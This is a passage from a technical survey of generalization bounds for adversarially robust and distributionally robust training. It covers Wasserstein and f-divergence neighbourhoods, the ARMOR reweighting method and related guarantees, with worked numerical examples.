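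At radius zero the bound reduces to the one for ordinary training, but it does not approach that bound as the radius ϱ shrinks to zero. In the earlier example, the losses are θx, with inputs x and slopes θ between 0 and 1. If the samples' average distance from 1 is more than ϱ, the best multiplier for slope θ is θ itself. The best multipliers for the whole class therefore fill the interval from 0 to 1 however small the positive radius is, and Λ = 1.

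The reduction also makes the adversary stronger. Suppose all the data sit at 0, and the loss is zero up to ½ and then rises linearly to 1 at x = 1. A hard-ball adversary of radius 0.1 can move each point by at most 0.1, so the robust loss stays at zero. A 1-Wasserstein adversary with the same radius can move a tenth of the probability to 1 and raise the loss to 0.1. More data does not remove this difference. The result is therefore an upper bound on the loss under attack, and it does not show that the hard-ball training problem converges to its population version.

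### Errors that scale with the attack

A simple argument improves the bound at small radii. The robust loss lies between the ordinary loss and the ordinary loss plus sϱ, both on the population and on the sample. The population and sample robust losses therefore differ by at most the ordinary sampling error plus sϱ. Lee and Raginsky use the same idea to show that ordinary training, without any adversary, has an excess robust risk of at most its ordinary excess risk plus sϱ. For s = 1 and ϱ = 8/255, sϱ is only 0.031, but it does not shrink as n grows.

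An and Gao (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, refined this argument. For p > 1 and a small radius, the adversary gains most by moving inputs along the gradient of the loss, so

$$F_r(\theta)\approx E_P[L_\theta]+\varrho\,\big(E_P\|\nabla L_\theta\|^q\big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

For p = 2 the second factor is the root-mean-square slope of the loss, and for p = ∞ it is the mean slope. The same approximation holds on the sample. The difference between the population and sample versions is the sum of the ordinary sampling error, ϱ times the sampling error of the second factor, and the approximation error.

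Their theorem for p > 1 turns this into a bound for all models at once. For p = 2 and losses whose gradients change smoothly, the addition to the ordinary bound has the form

$$\varrho\cdot\frac{2\mathcal R_n(\text{squared slopes})+s^2\sqrt{t/2n}}{2g}+C\varrho^2,$$

with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ᵗ. Here g is a lower limit on the root-mean-square slope of every model, and C depends on the losses but not on n or ϱ. The coefficient of the linear term normally falls like 1/√n, so the part that remains for large n is of order ϱ². With less smoothness, or with p below 2, the remaining power of ϱ is lower but still above 1.

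Losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks, add a further term for data that lie near a kink. If the data have bounded density there, this term is also of order ϱ². In a large network, however, most inputs may lie within ϱ of some kink, in which case the term is of order ϱ.

The case p = 1 is less favourable because the adversary may use the whole budget on a few samples from which the loss rises most steeply. Its gain then depends on the number of such samples and on how far the loss keeps rising steeply. For p = 1, the theorem's remainder contains a part proportional to ϱ that need not vanish as n grows with the radius fixed.

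An and Gao argue that this scaling suits adversarial robustness, where the radius is tiny. A weak attacker should add little to the sampling error, but a bound without ϱ does not shrink as the attacker gets weaker. They consider Lee and Raginsky's bound, which comes from work on domain adaptation, most useful when the radius is not extremely small.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022) similarly concluded in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* that, for a fixed radius, the gap between sample and population depends on the complexity of both the losses and their slopes. They proved that the error of the slope approximation is of order ϱ² for p ≥ 2 and ϱᵖ for p between 1 and 2, and that ϱᵖ cannot be improved in general.

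Birrell and Shen object that neither bound tends to zero as n grows. They are right, and this rules out both theorems as proofs that adversarial training is consistent at a fixed radius. But the leftover comes from the method of proof. With p = 2 and the loss x²/2 on the whole line, the robust loss is exactly

$$\tfrac12(A+\varrho)^2=\tfrac12A^2+\varrho A+\tfrac12\varrho^2,$$

where A is the root-mean-square input. The last term is the same for the sample and the population, so it cancels from their difference, which then vanishes as n grows. The proof bounds the approximation error separately on each side and adds the two, so nothing cancels. (This loss has no largest slope, so it falls outside the theorem, but the algebra shows what is lost.)

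The slope bound also requires every model's loss to have a typical slope of at least g, and the bound gets worse as g falls. A class that contains a model with a constant loss violates this condition. Birrell and Shen's theorem has no such condition.

### What "radius-free" means

Birrell and Shen bound the excess robust risk by 4D_n plus a deviation term. This bound does not depend on the neighbourhood size r, because their proof does not require an upper limit on the multiplier λ. For p > 1, the part of the bound due to λ is a constant divided by √n, however small r is.

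The robust loss still depends on r, although the bound on the difference between its sample and population values does not. In the earlier soft-ball example, the robust loss is 0.1 + √r.

The proof also shows that, with the stated probability, the bound holds for every budget r simultaneously, although the theorem does not state this. The proof controls the deviations of all transformed losses for all λ > 0 at once, in a step that does not involve r. One can therefore train at several budgets, look at the results and then choose r without correcting for the choice.

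| Bound | Addition for the neighbourhood | Fixed radius, n grows | Fixed n, radius shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Raginsky, all slopes at most s | 48sDᵖ/(√n ϱᵖ⁻¹) | Vanishes | Grows if p > 1, constant if p = 1 |
| Lee and Raginsky, one well-behaved model | Order 1/(√n ϱᵖ) | Vanishes | Grows |
| Tu and colleagues, p = 1 | 12√π ΛD/√n | Vanishes, but for a larger ball than the attacker's | Can stay constant until the radius is zero |
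| An and Gao, p = 2, smooth losses | Order ϱ/√n plus order ϱ² | The ϱ² part remains | Vanishes |
| An and Gao, p = 1 | Order ϱ | Part can remain | Vanishes |
| Birrell and Shen, p > 1 or soft ball | Constant/√n | Vanishes | Constant |

Kim and Kwon instead bound the generalization error of adversarial training by the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. This distance shrinks slowly as the sample grows if the data are high-dimensional, but the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the distribution, which can be far lower than the number of pixels.

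Lee and Raginsky point out that a larger radius can make learning easier while raising the robust loss. So a bound that falls as the radius grows is not a reason to train against a stronger attack.

This trade-off matters mainly when the training data come from one distribution and the model will be used on another, the target distribution. Lee and Raginsky treat this case with a radius large enough for the ball to contain the target distribution. Their bound on the ordinary excess risk under that distribution includes a term 2sϱ, which increases with ϱ, as well as the decreasing term in 1/ϱᵖ⁻¹. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) also allows smaller radii. Its bound has a shift term, which is zero once the ball contains the target distribution, and a penalty for the extra worst-case loss, which grows with the radius.

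### The numbers at 8/255

Birrell and Shen misquote the factor in Lee and Raginsky's bound. They give it as r to the power −(p−1), "in our notation", but in that notation r is the budget, so r = ϱᵖ and the factor 1/ϱᵖ⁻¹ is r to the power −(p−1)/p. For p = 2 and ϱ = 8/255, the budget is 0.00098, the correct factor is 31.9 and the misquoted one is 1,016. The misquotation therefore makes the earlier bound look 32 times worse than it is. Their objection still holds, because the correct factor also tends to infinity as r shrinks.

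Now let p = 2, s = D = β = 1 and n = 50,000. A diameter of 1 is right for images with pixel values from 0 to 1 if distance means the largest change in any pixel. Lee and Raginsky count labels as part of the sample and give label changes a finite cost. Their argument also works with fixed labels, with the highest finite cost in place of Dᵖ. The radius term is then

$$\frac{48}{\sqrt{50{,}000}\cdot8/255}\approx6.8.$$

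In Birrell and Shen's formula for a power penalty, the multiplier's part of D_n is 24√(2 × 1.125)/√n = 36/√n. It enters four times, which gives

$$\frac{144}{\sqrt{50{,}000}}\approx0.64.$$

Both formulas have the same model-class term, but the radius term is 6.8 in the first and 0.64 in the second. Since the loss is at most 1, the first bound is vacuous, while the second leaves a little room for the model-class term. Reducing the radius term to 0.1 takes 234 million samples with the first formula and 2.1 million with the second.

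The two terms are equal at ϱ = 1/3, and above that radius the older bound is smaller. The crossing point depends on the constants. If the loss is ten times as steep and the other constants are unchanged, it is 0.96, close to the radius at which the ball contains every distribution. Birrell and Shen's formula therefore improves most on the older bound when the loss is steep and the attack is small.

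The order p of the Wasserstein distance matters even more. At p = 10 the older term is about 7 × 10¹² and the newer one about 1.4. Neither approaches the hard-ball result as p grows, although the hard ball is the limit of the p-Wasserstein balls and its bound has no term for λ. At p = 1 the older term is the smaller one, at 0.21 for every radius, while the newer closed formula adds between 0.30 and 0.53, depending on the number of parameters. The dependence on neighbourhood size that Birrell and Shen report for Wasserstein balls is therefore an improvement only for p > 1.

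An and Gao's bound can be evaluated only if the constant C is known. Its excess-risk version includes a term of about 2Cϱ² ≈ 0.002C that remains at any sample size, so C would have to exceed roughly 330 for this term to match 0.64. For smooth losses with moderate constants, An and Gao's bound is therefore the more informative one at this sample size, even though it does not converge to zero, but for deep networks C could easily be far larger.

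### A finer grid for the multiplier

Most of the difference between 6.8 and 0.64 comes from how the proofs count values of the multiplier λ. The older term is proportional to how much a transformed loss would change if it changed at the fastest possible rate over the whole range of λ. Here that change would be 31.9, although no loss can change by more than 1.

Another theorem of Lee and Raginsky handles λ much more cheaply. At a single fixed multiplier, the transformed losses need no larger cover than the original ones. The proof applies this to λ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and allots the k-th value a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/k². Any other λ can then be rounded up to the next whole number. A higher price never raises the transformed loss, and the rounding adds at most r to λr. If λₙ is the best multiplier on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2t²), for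 every model,

$$F_r(\theta)\le F_{n,r}(\theta)+r+\frac{24J}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\Big(t+\sqrt{\log(\lambda_n+1)}\Big).$$

In the example, λₙ is at most 31.9, so the budget and the multiplier together add at most 0.0093. The same bound holds in the other direction, and adding the two gives 0.019 for the excess risk, compared with 6.8 from the theorem designed to bound excess risk.

The r on the right does not vanish with n, but whole numbers are an arbitrary choice of grid. Suppose the spacing is β/(r√n) instead. Rounding then costs at most β/√n. Since λ never needs to exceed β/r, the grid has at most √n + 1 points, and the bound becomes

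$$F_r(\theta)\le F_{n,r}(\theta)+\frac{24J}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\Big(t+1+\sqrt{\log(\sqrt n+1)}\Big).$$

This bound contains no radius, slope or maximum cost. It requires bounded losses, a finite J and a transport cost for which the dual formula holds, but the losses need not be Lipschitz. Apart from t, the last term is 0.015 at n = 50,000, so the excess risk rises by 0.03 instead of 0.64. The drawback is an extra factor of √log n in the rate, which stays small at any realistic sample size. A cap on λ therefore makes the bound depend on the radius only if the grid does not scale with the cap.

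### Where the free distance δ enters

A bound that does not depend on r may still depend on δ, the distance an input can move at no cost. In Birrell and Shen's soft-ball bound, δ appears only through M, the highest finite cost. If the input space has diameter D, the longest move exceeds δ by D − δ, so M = ψ(D − δ), where ψ gives the cost of the excess distance. Increasing δ lowers M and makes the bound slightly smaller.

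With ψ(t) = t² and D = 1, raising δ from 0 to 8/255 lowers M from 1 to 0.94 and the multiplier's part of the bound from 0.644 to 0.642. For the hard ball, M is zero and δ does not appear in the bound.

The true error can still vary with δ. The covering argument only limits how far apart two attacked losses can be, and the actual differences can change a good deal with δ. In the CIFAR-10 experiments mentioned earlier, robust overfitting was worse at larger perturbation sizes.

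Other bounds do depend on δ. Tu and colleagues note that the complexity terms in two contemporary studies, *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* and one by Yin and colleagues, grow linearly with δ. An and Gao's theorem covers p = ∞, which is the hard ball with δ = ϱ. In that case, the added term is δ times the sampling error of the slopes, plus terms in higher powers of δ. This dependence on δ agrees with the direction of the experimental results, though an upper bound cannot explain them.

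Unlike r, δ also has to be chosen before one looks at the data, because changing it changes the transformed losses. The correction for trying several values is small. With ten candidates for δ, β = 1, n = 50,000 and one-sided 95% confidence, the deviation term for the robust loss rises from 0.0055 to 0.0073.

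## Adding reweighting of the training samples

A transport adversary can alter every training sample, but each sample still has weight 1/n in the average loss. An f-divergence adversary can change these weights but not the samples. Birrell and Ebrahimi combined the two in a single neighbourhood and named the resulting training methods ARMOR (Adversarially Robust Models with Optimal-Transport-Regularized Divergences).

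### The cheapest two-stage path

The adversary turns P into Q in two stages. It first reweights P into an intermediate distribution P̃, which costs D_f(P̃‖P), and then moves P̃ onto Q, which costs C(P̃, Q). The OT-regularized f-divergence is the lowest total cost over all choices of P̃:

$$D_f^c(Q\|P)=\inf_{\tilde P}\big\{D_f(\tilde P\|P)+C(\tilde P,Q)\big\}.$$

For example, let P put weight ½ on each of two inputs with the same label, 0.2 and 0.8, and let Q put 0.9 on 0.201 and 0.1 on 0.8. The cost of reweighting is the KL divergence, and the transport cost is the distance moved. Reweighting alone cannot put any mass at 0.201. Moving alone costs 0.240, mostly from moving 0.4 of the probability from 0.8 to 0.201. Changing the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 and then shifting the first input by 0.001 costs 0.369. The lowest-cost combination changes the weights to about 0.645 and 0.355, at a cost of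 0.043, and then moves 0.255 of the probability from 0.8 to 0.201, at a cost of 0.153, for a total of 0.196.

If the two inputs have different labels, no probability can move between them, so only reweighting can change the share of each class, and the cost is 0.369. Reweighting removes one of the earlier obstacles to a neighbourhood that contains the population, because correcting a sample's share of cats from 10.1% to 10% requires a KL divergence of only 0.0000055.

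The adversary can skip either stage, so the combined cost is at most the smaller of D_f(Q‖P) and C(P, Q). The neighbourhood therefore contains both the f-divergence ball and the transport ball with the same budget r, and its robust loss is at least as high as that of either ball.

Multiplying the transport cost by a constant s changes the balance between the stages. For the KL divergence and the α-divergences defined below, Birrell and Ebrahimi prove that

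$$\lim_{s\to\infty}D_f^{sc}(Q\|P)=D_f(Q\|P),\qquad \lim_{s\to0}\frac1s D_f^{sc}(Q\|P)=C(P,Q).$$

As s grows, the penalty for moving samples grows without limit, so only reweighting remains. As s shrinks toward zero, dividing the total by s keeps the penalty for moving at c and makes the penalty for reweighting grow without limit, so only moving remains. The robust losses converge in the same way on compact sample spaces, provided the losses do not jump downwards in the limit.

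The first limit requires every move to have a positive cost. This excludes hard and soft balls, which let the adversary move inputs by up to δ at zero cost, however large s is. Under a hard ball, s has no effect because every cost is zero or infinite. The adversary then uses the whole budget r for reweighting, and letting r shrink to zero gives standard adversarial training.

### The dual problem

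The dual has one more variable than the transport dual, a real number ρ (unrelated to the radius ϱ). In the notation of Birrell and Shen,

$$\sup_{Q:\,D_f^c(Q\|P)\le r}E_Q[L]=\inf_{\lambda>0,\;\rho\in\mathbb R}\Big\{\lambda r+\rho+\lambda E_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{L^\lambda-\rho}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},$$

where f*(v) is the largest value of vt − f(t) over weights t ≥ 0. The formula comes from three steps.

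1. Put a price λ on the budget. The adversary then maximizes E_Q[L] − λD_f(P̃‖P) − λC(P̃, Q) over both P̃ and Q.
2. For any given P̃, the best moves give the average of the transformed loss L^λ under P̃, as in the transport dual.
3. The adversary still has to choose a weight w ≥ 0 for each sample, and the weights must average 1. With ρ as the multiplier for this constraint, the adversary maximizes (L^λ − ρ)w − λf(w) at each sample. The maximum is λf*((L^λ − ρ)/λ).

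The theorem holds for any P, any measurable loss that is bounded below and any f that rules out negative weights, provided the cost satisfies the same conditions as in the transport dual. For a fixed model, the objective is jointly convex in λ and ρ, so every local minimum is global.

For the KL divergence, f(t) = t log t, and one can solve for ρ by hand. This leaves the logarithm of an average exponential:

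$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log E_P\big[\exp(L^\lambda/\lambda)\big]\Big\}.$$

For an α-divergence with α > 1,

$$f_\alpha(t)=\frac{t^\alpha-1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)},\qquad f_\alpha^*(v)=\frac{(\alpha-1)^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha}\max\{v,0\}^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}+\frac1{\alpha(\alpha-1)},$$

and the trainer has to find ρ numerically.

The dual also gives the adversary's weights. At the best λ and ρ, sample i has weight

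$$p_i=\frac1n\,(f^*)'\Big(\frac{L^\lambda(z_i)-\rho}{\lambda}\Big).$$

These weights add up to 1, because the derivative of the objective with respect to ρ is zero at the optimum. Under KL, pᵢ is proportional to exp(L^λ(zᵢ)/λ), so every sample keeps some weight. Under an α-divergence, a sample whose transformed loss is at or below ρ has weight zero. It can regain weight later in training if its transformed loss rises above ρ, which also changes as the model changes.

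### Three samples

Suppose three training samples have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 after a hard-ball attack. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.57. With KL reweighting and λ = 0.5, dividing each loss by λ and then exponentiating gives 1.49, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing these by their sum gives weights of about 0.13, 0.23 and 0.64, which raise the average loss to 0.78. These weights have a KL divergence of 0.21 from equal weights, so λ = 0.5 is the best multiplier for a budget of r = 0.21.

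| Divergence | λ | Weights | Average loss | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.57 | 0 |
| KL | 5 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| KL | 0.5 | 0.13, 0.23, 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| KL | 0.25 | 0.03, 0.12, 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| α = 2 | 0.5 | 0.09, 0.29, 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| α = 2 | 0.25 | 0, 0.17, 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

For a small budget r, an f-divergence adversary adds approximately a constant times √r times the standard deviation of the losses to the average loss. In *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) cite earlier work for this approximation. For KL the constant is √2, and at r = 0.21 the approximation gives 0.779, compared with the exact value of 0.780. Because the added term grows with the standard deviation, reweighting favours models whose losses under attack are similar across samples.

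Under a soft ball, λ sets both the penalty for moving a sample and the temperature of the weights. A larger budget lowers λ, so the adversary moves samples farther and concentrates more weight on the worst ones. To change one effect relative to the other, the trainer has to rescale the transport cost. The weights depend on the transformed losses, which already have the penalty for moving subtracted.

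### The ARMOR training loop

For each batch of training data, ARMOR goes through four steps.

1. **Generate adversarial samples.** Start near each input, with a little random noise, and take several gradient steps that raise the loss minus λ times the transport cost.
2. **Compute the weights.** With the adversarial samples fixed, the transformed losses and the current λ and ρ determine how much each sample counts.
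3. **Update the dual variables.** Take a gradient step on λ, and on ρ for an α-divergence, to lower the dual objective. Alternatively, solve for them exactly on the batch.
4. **Update the model.** Take a gradient step on θ for the same objective.

Under KL, the gradient of the log-average-exponential with respect to θ is the sum of the gradients of the individual losses, each multiplied by its weight pᵢ, so ordinary automatic differentiation applies the weights without separate code. Solving for the dual variables exactly takes slightly more computation, but Birrell and Ebrahimi report that it improved results in most cases and removed the need to tune a learning rate for λ.

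Working in batches changes the objective, because the logarithm of a batch average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the average over all the data. In the three-sample example with λ = 0.5, the logarithmic term is 0.676 over all three samples. It averages 0.643 over batches of two and 0.567 over batches of one, which leave nothing to reweight. Small batches therefore weaken the adversary. They also limit the useful KL budget, because putting all the weight on one sample in a batch of 128 gives a KL divergence of only ln 128 ≈ 4.9.

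The cost in Birrell and Ebrahimi's soft-ball experiments is a constant times the sum, over all pixels, of the squared excess over δ. This cost is zero within the ball and at least the same constant times the largest squared excess, so it satisfies Birrell and Shen's condition on the cost with a quadratic ψ.

Several variants limit the adversary. One mixes the original data into the neighbourhood, making the objective t times the ordinary loss plus 1 − t times the robust loss. Another applies the adversary to only one class, for example when only missed detections matter. A third replaces f with a function f_β whose conjugate is βf*(v) + (1 − β)v, so each sample has a weight of at least (1 − β)/n. With β = ½ and λ = 0.5, the KL weights in the example become 0.23, 0.28 and 0.49. The reweighting disappears as β falls to zero, and Birrell and Ebrahimi found that performance on MNIST also declined.

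### Moving first and reweighting afterwards

Liu and colleagues reverse the order of the stages and give each its own budget. Their adversary first moves the data by an average distance of at most ε, which gives a distribution P̃, and then chooses any Q with KL(P̃‖Q) ≤ r. They call the combination a smoothed KL divergence.

The transport cost of moving a sample depends on whether the adversary reweights it before or after the move. In the three-sample example, suppose that moving the third sample has a transport cost of 0.3 per unit of probability. The move then costs 0.19 if the adversary has already raised the sample's weight to 0.64, but 0.1 if the weight is still ⅓.

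The direction of the KL divergence matters more, because KL(P̃‖Q) stays finite when Q contains new points. The adversary can therefore put up to 1 − e^(−r) of the probability (19% when r = 0.21) anywhere in the sample space, including on inputs with the wrong label. In Birrell and Ebrahimi's neighbourhood, reweighting creates no new points, and moving a sample to a new place always incurs the transport cost.

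Using separate budgets is a minor difference by comparison. Liu and colleagues prove that limiting the sum of the two costs with a single budget gives the same robust loss as the worst-case split of that budget between the stages.

For a compact sample space, any ε > 0 and losses that do not jump downwards in the limit, the probability that any decision's true expected loss exceeds its robust loss falls at the rate e^(−rn). This upper bound requires the smoothing, because under plain KL, with a uniform population on the interval from −1 to 1 and any r, there is a continuous loss for which some decision violates the bound with probability 1. As ε shrinks to zero, the smoothed neighbourhoods approach the smallest closed, convex neighbourhood that could give such a guarantee, so for small ε the bound is close to the tightest possible at that rate.

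*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) adapts this idea to adversarial training. The adversary may move every sample within a permitted set, usually the δ-ball. It may also replace a fraction a of the samples with anything, and then choose a distribution within KL divergence r of the result. The parameters δ, a and r correspond to test-time attacks, corrupted training data and sampling error, respectively. If less than a fraction a of the training data is corrupted and the test-time attack stays strictly inside the permitted set, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−rn+O(1)), the robust training loss is at least the loss under attack for every model at once.

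Computing this robust loss requires solving a convex problem for the weights of the n adversarial samples and of one additional point, the worst in the whole sample space. Training replaces that point with the worst adversarial sample in the batch and finds the adversarial samples with PGD. Both approximations can only lower the computed loss, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the loss computed during training.

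### Transporting the weight along with the sample

*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) attaches a weight w to each outcome and lets one transport plan change both. The weights must average 1, either overall or separately for each original sample. If they need to average 1 only overall and the transport cost is f(w) + w·c, where c is the cost of moving the outcome, the result is the OT-regularized f-divergence. Replacing w·c with c corresponds to moving outcomes before reweighting them. Other costs give Wasserstein and f-divergence neighbourhoods, so the framework is useful for comparing designs, but the paper proves no finite-sample guarantee.

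Its general duality theorem requires a compact sample space. Chen and Roth (2026), in *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport*, replace compactness with three conditions: some slack in the budget, a way to repair plans that slightly violate the constraint on the weights, and control over very large losses. They also give an example in which the repair condition does not hold and duality fails. Birrell and Ebrahimi's dual does not need compactness either.

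### Spreading each sample over its ball

An f-divergence can also act on the transport plan and leave the sample weights alone. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, start from the hard-ball problem and penalize the adversary for departing from a reference plan that spreads each sample uniformly over its ball. Each sample keeps its weight of 1/n, and the adversary chooses only where in the ball that weight goes. With a KL penalty of strength κ, the objective is

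$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\kappa\log E_{\tilde z\sim\text{uniform on the ball around }z_i}\big[\exp(L(\tilde z)/\kappa)\big].$$

ARMOR takes the logarithm of an average over samples, whereas the penalty here takes the logarithm of an average over positions around each sample. The penalty also serves a different purpose, replacing the hard-to-compute maximum over the ball with a smooth quantity that random sampling can estimate.

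The penalty weakens the attack. Suppose the loss is zero at a training point and rises with slope 1 across the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 around it. The hard-ball adversary reaches 0.1, while the penalized adversary reaches 0.095 with κ = 0.001, 0.070 with κ = 0.01 and only 0.016 with κ = 0.1. If 3,072 pixels share the same effect equally, κ has to be 3,072 times smaller to give these values. Wang and colleagues show that the penalized problem's optimal value on the sample is, apart from a small residual error, an upper confidence bound on its optimal value on the population.

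Entropic regularization of Wasserstein DRO, such as Sinkhorn DRO, is closely related. It penalizes the KL divergence between the transport plan and a reference plan, which spreads the adversary's choices but again leaves the weights of the training samples unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that the earlier entropic method does not cover the hard ball, whose cost can be infinite. The regularized models of Azizian and colleagues use a reference plan that adds Gaussian noise to each sample, and their guarantee is also an upper bound.

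| Approach | What the adversary may do | Finite-sample guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Birrell and Ebrahimi | Reweight existing samples, then move them, within one budget | Convergence to the population problem for classification, proved by Birrell and Shen |
| Liu and colleagues | Move samples, then change weights and add some new points | Upper bound on the true expected loss |
| Bennouna and colleagues | Attack every sample, replace a fraction of them, then change weights and add some new points | Upper bound on the loss under attack |
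| Blanchet and colleagues | Change outcomes and weights together, at a price set by the chosen cost | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Spread each sample over its ball, with weights fixed | Upper bound on the penalized population problem, up to a small error |
| Entropic regularization | Spread each sample around a reference plan, with weights fixed | Upper bound in the version of Azizian and colleagues |

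### An upper bound does not imply convergence

Suppose a loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and there is no attack. With r = 0.1, the KL adversary of Liu and colleagues raises the average loss to about 0.71 without moving any sample. This is a valid upper bound on the true value of 0.5, but it stays at 0.71 as n grows. To close the gap, r has to shrink. Liu and colleagues show that r of order 1/n is enough for a fixed ε and confidence level.

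The upper bound does have one advantage over Birrell and Shen's bound, in that it does not depend on how rich the class of models is. This matters because neural networks often have more parameters than training samples.

In exchange, the upper bound depends on the size of the sample space. One version of Liu and colleagues' theorem lets the adversary move every sample by ε and a fraction ε of the probability anywhere, and bounds the failure probability by

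$$\Big(\frac8\varepsilon\Big)^{N(\varepsilon/2)}e^{-rn},$$

where N(ε/2) is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the sample space. For inputs between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, ten balls are enough, and n = 50,000 gives 95% confidence at r ≈ 0.0009. A ten-dimensional unit cube needs at least four trillion balls, so the required r is above 300 million. The adversary can then put practically all the probability on the single worst point, and the bound is vacuous. Images have thousands of dimensions, so at realistic sample sizes the theorem is informative only about the asymptotic rate.

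Because the population problem includes the reweighting, training with a fixed r converges to the best model against an adversary who can make difficult inputs more common. That model may not be the best against an attacker who only perturbs images. Suppose model A has the losses 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from the example, and model B has a loss of 0.7 on every sample. With r = 0.21 under KL, A's robust loss is 0.78 and B's is 0.70, so training selects B. Against the image attacker alone, A is better, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.70. The reweighted robust loss is still an upper bound on the loss under the plain attack, but a small excess risk against one adversary does not imply a small excess risk against the other.

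### When reweighting is a poor choice

Mislabelled samples show most clearly how reweighting can harm training. As long as the model predicts the true class, a sample with a wrong label has a high loss, so the adversary gives it extra weight. Suppose 1% of the samples are mislabelled and have a loss of 3, while the rest have a loss of 0.3. Under KL with λ = 1, the mislabelled samples receive 13% of the weight. This requires a budget of 0.22, about the same as in the three-sample example. With λ = 0.5, their share is 69%, so most of the gradient pushes the model towards wrong answers. With λ = 1, the f_β variant with β = ½ reduces their share from 13% to 7%. Correcting or removing suspicious labels before training addresses the cause.

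Extra weight on high losses is not always harmful, however, when labels are noisy. Bennouna and colleagues assigned random wrong labels to up to 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained with the allowance a for corrupted samples, but with r = 0. This also shifts weight to the highest losses, yet it lowered the test loss, and the benefit grew with the share of wrong labels. Very large values of a made the model too cautious. The test loss may have fallen partly because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a more cautious model can have a lower loss without classifying more images correctly. The experiments did not test KL reweighting.

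Reweighting also makes little sense when the goal is to minimize the average loss under attack and the frequencies of easy and difficult inputs are known and will not change. It gives extra weight to genuine outliers, such as images too blurred for anyone to classify, just as it does to mislabeled samples, although no model can do well on these outliers.

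## Proving the bound when samples are moved and reweighted

When the adversary can also reweight samples, the robust loss is no longer a plain average of transformed losses. In the dual formula for the OT-regularized f-divergence, write ν for ρ/λ and collect everything except the charge λr for the budget into one term:

$$F_r(\theta)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\{\lambda r+A_P(\theta,\lambda)\},\qquad A_P(\theta,\lambda)=\lambda\inf_{\nu\in\mathbb R}\Big\{\nu+E_P\big[f^*(L_\theta^\lambda/\lambda-\nu)\big]\Big\}.$$

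A_P is the maximum, over all reweightings of P, of the average transformed loss minus λ times the f-divergence. For KL it equals λ log E_P[exp(L_θ^λ/λ)]. The robust loss on the sample has the same form with Pₙ in place of P, and the term λr is again the same in both. So it is enough to bound the difference between A_P and A_{Pₙ} for all models and multipliers at once.

For a fixed λ, and ignoring the transport, A_P belongs to a family of risk measures called optimized certainty equivalents, which also includes the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. In *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, Lee, Park and Shin (2020) proved error bounds for models that minimize such a measure on a sample. Their measure is chosen in advance, whereas the adversary's changes with λ, becoming more sensitive to high losses as λ falls.

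### Why small multipliers cause trouble

If losses lie between 0 and β, the scaled losses L_θ^λ/λ can be as high as β/λ, which grows without bound as λ approaches zero. Birrell (2024), in *Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals*, had already studied the inner minimization over ν for generative adversarial networks. One lemma confines ν to an interval whose length is the range of the scaled losses, here β/λ. Another shows that the rate at which A_P changes with the losses is at most (f*)′(f′(1) + β/λ). For KL this bound is e^(β/λ). With β = 1 it is 55 at λ = 0.25, about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and about 5 × 10⁸ at λ = 0.05.

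The difficulty does arise with reweighting alone. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the loss is x², and every input in the population is 0 except for one in 50,000, which is 1. A KL adversary with r = 0.1 can raise the share of 1s to 1.7%, so the population robust loss is 0.017. But a sample of 50,000 has a 37% probability of containing no 1s. Every sampled loss is then zero, so no choice of weights can raise the average. For α = 2, the gap between the population and sample robust losses is smaller, at 0.002.

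Now suppose the adversary can also move inputs, at a cost equal to the squared distance. If every input in the sample is at 0, the adversary can use its budget to move a tenth of them to 1, which gives a robust loss of 0.1. The robust loss on the population is 0.10003. The gap falls from 0.017 to 0.00003 because the adversary can reach the high loss at 1 even when the sample contains no input there. The proof for small λ depends on this effect.

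### Removing λ by hand

In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) studied reweighting without transport as a way to improve performance on rare or difficult groups. In one experiment, 1% of the training digits were typed and the rest were handwritten. Their method lowered the error on typed nines from 10.7% to 5.8%, while accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

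They use Cressie-Read divergences, which for α > 1 are the same as the α-divergences. (The two versions of f differ by a multiple of t − 1, which averages to zero.) In the dual for these divergences, λ appears only as λ and as λ to the power −1/(α−1), so one can minimize over it by hand:

$$\sup_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P)\le r}E_Q[L]=\inf_{\rho\in\mathbb R}\Big\{\rho+c\,\big(E_P[\max\{L-\rho,0\}^{\alpha_*}]\big)^{1/\alpha_*}\Big\},$$

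where c = (1 + α(α−1)r)^(1/α) and α_* = α/(α−1). Nothing is divided by λ any more.

Birrell and Shen could not use this formula because λ separates out only when f is essentially a power, and their theorem also covers KL and other divergences. Even for α-divergences, transport replaces the loss in the formula with the transformed loss, which depends on λ, so minimizing over λ no longer gives a closed expression.

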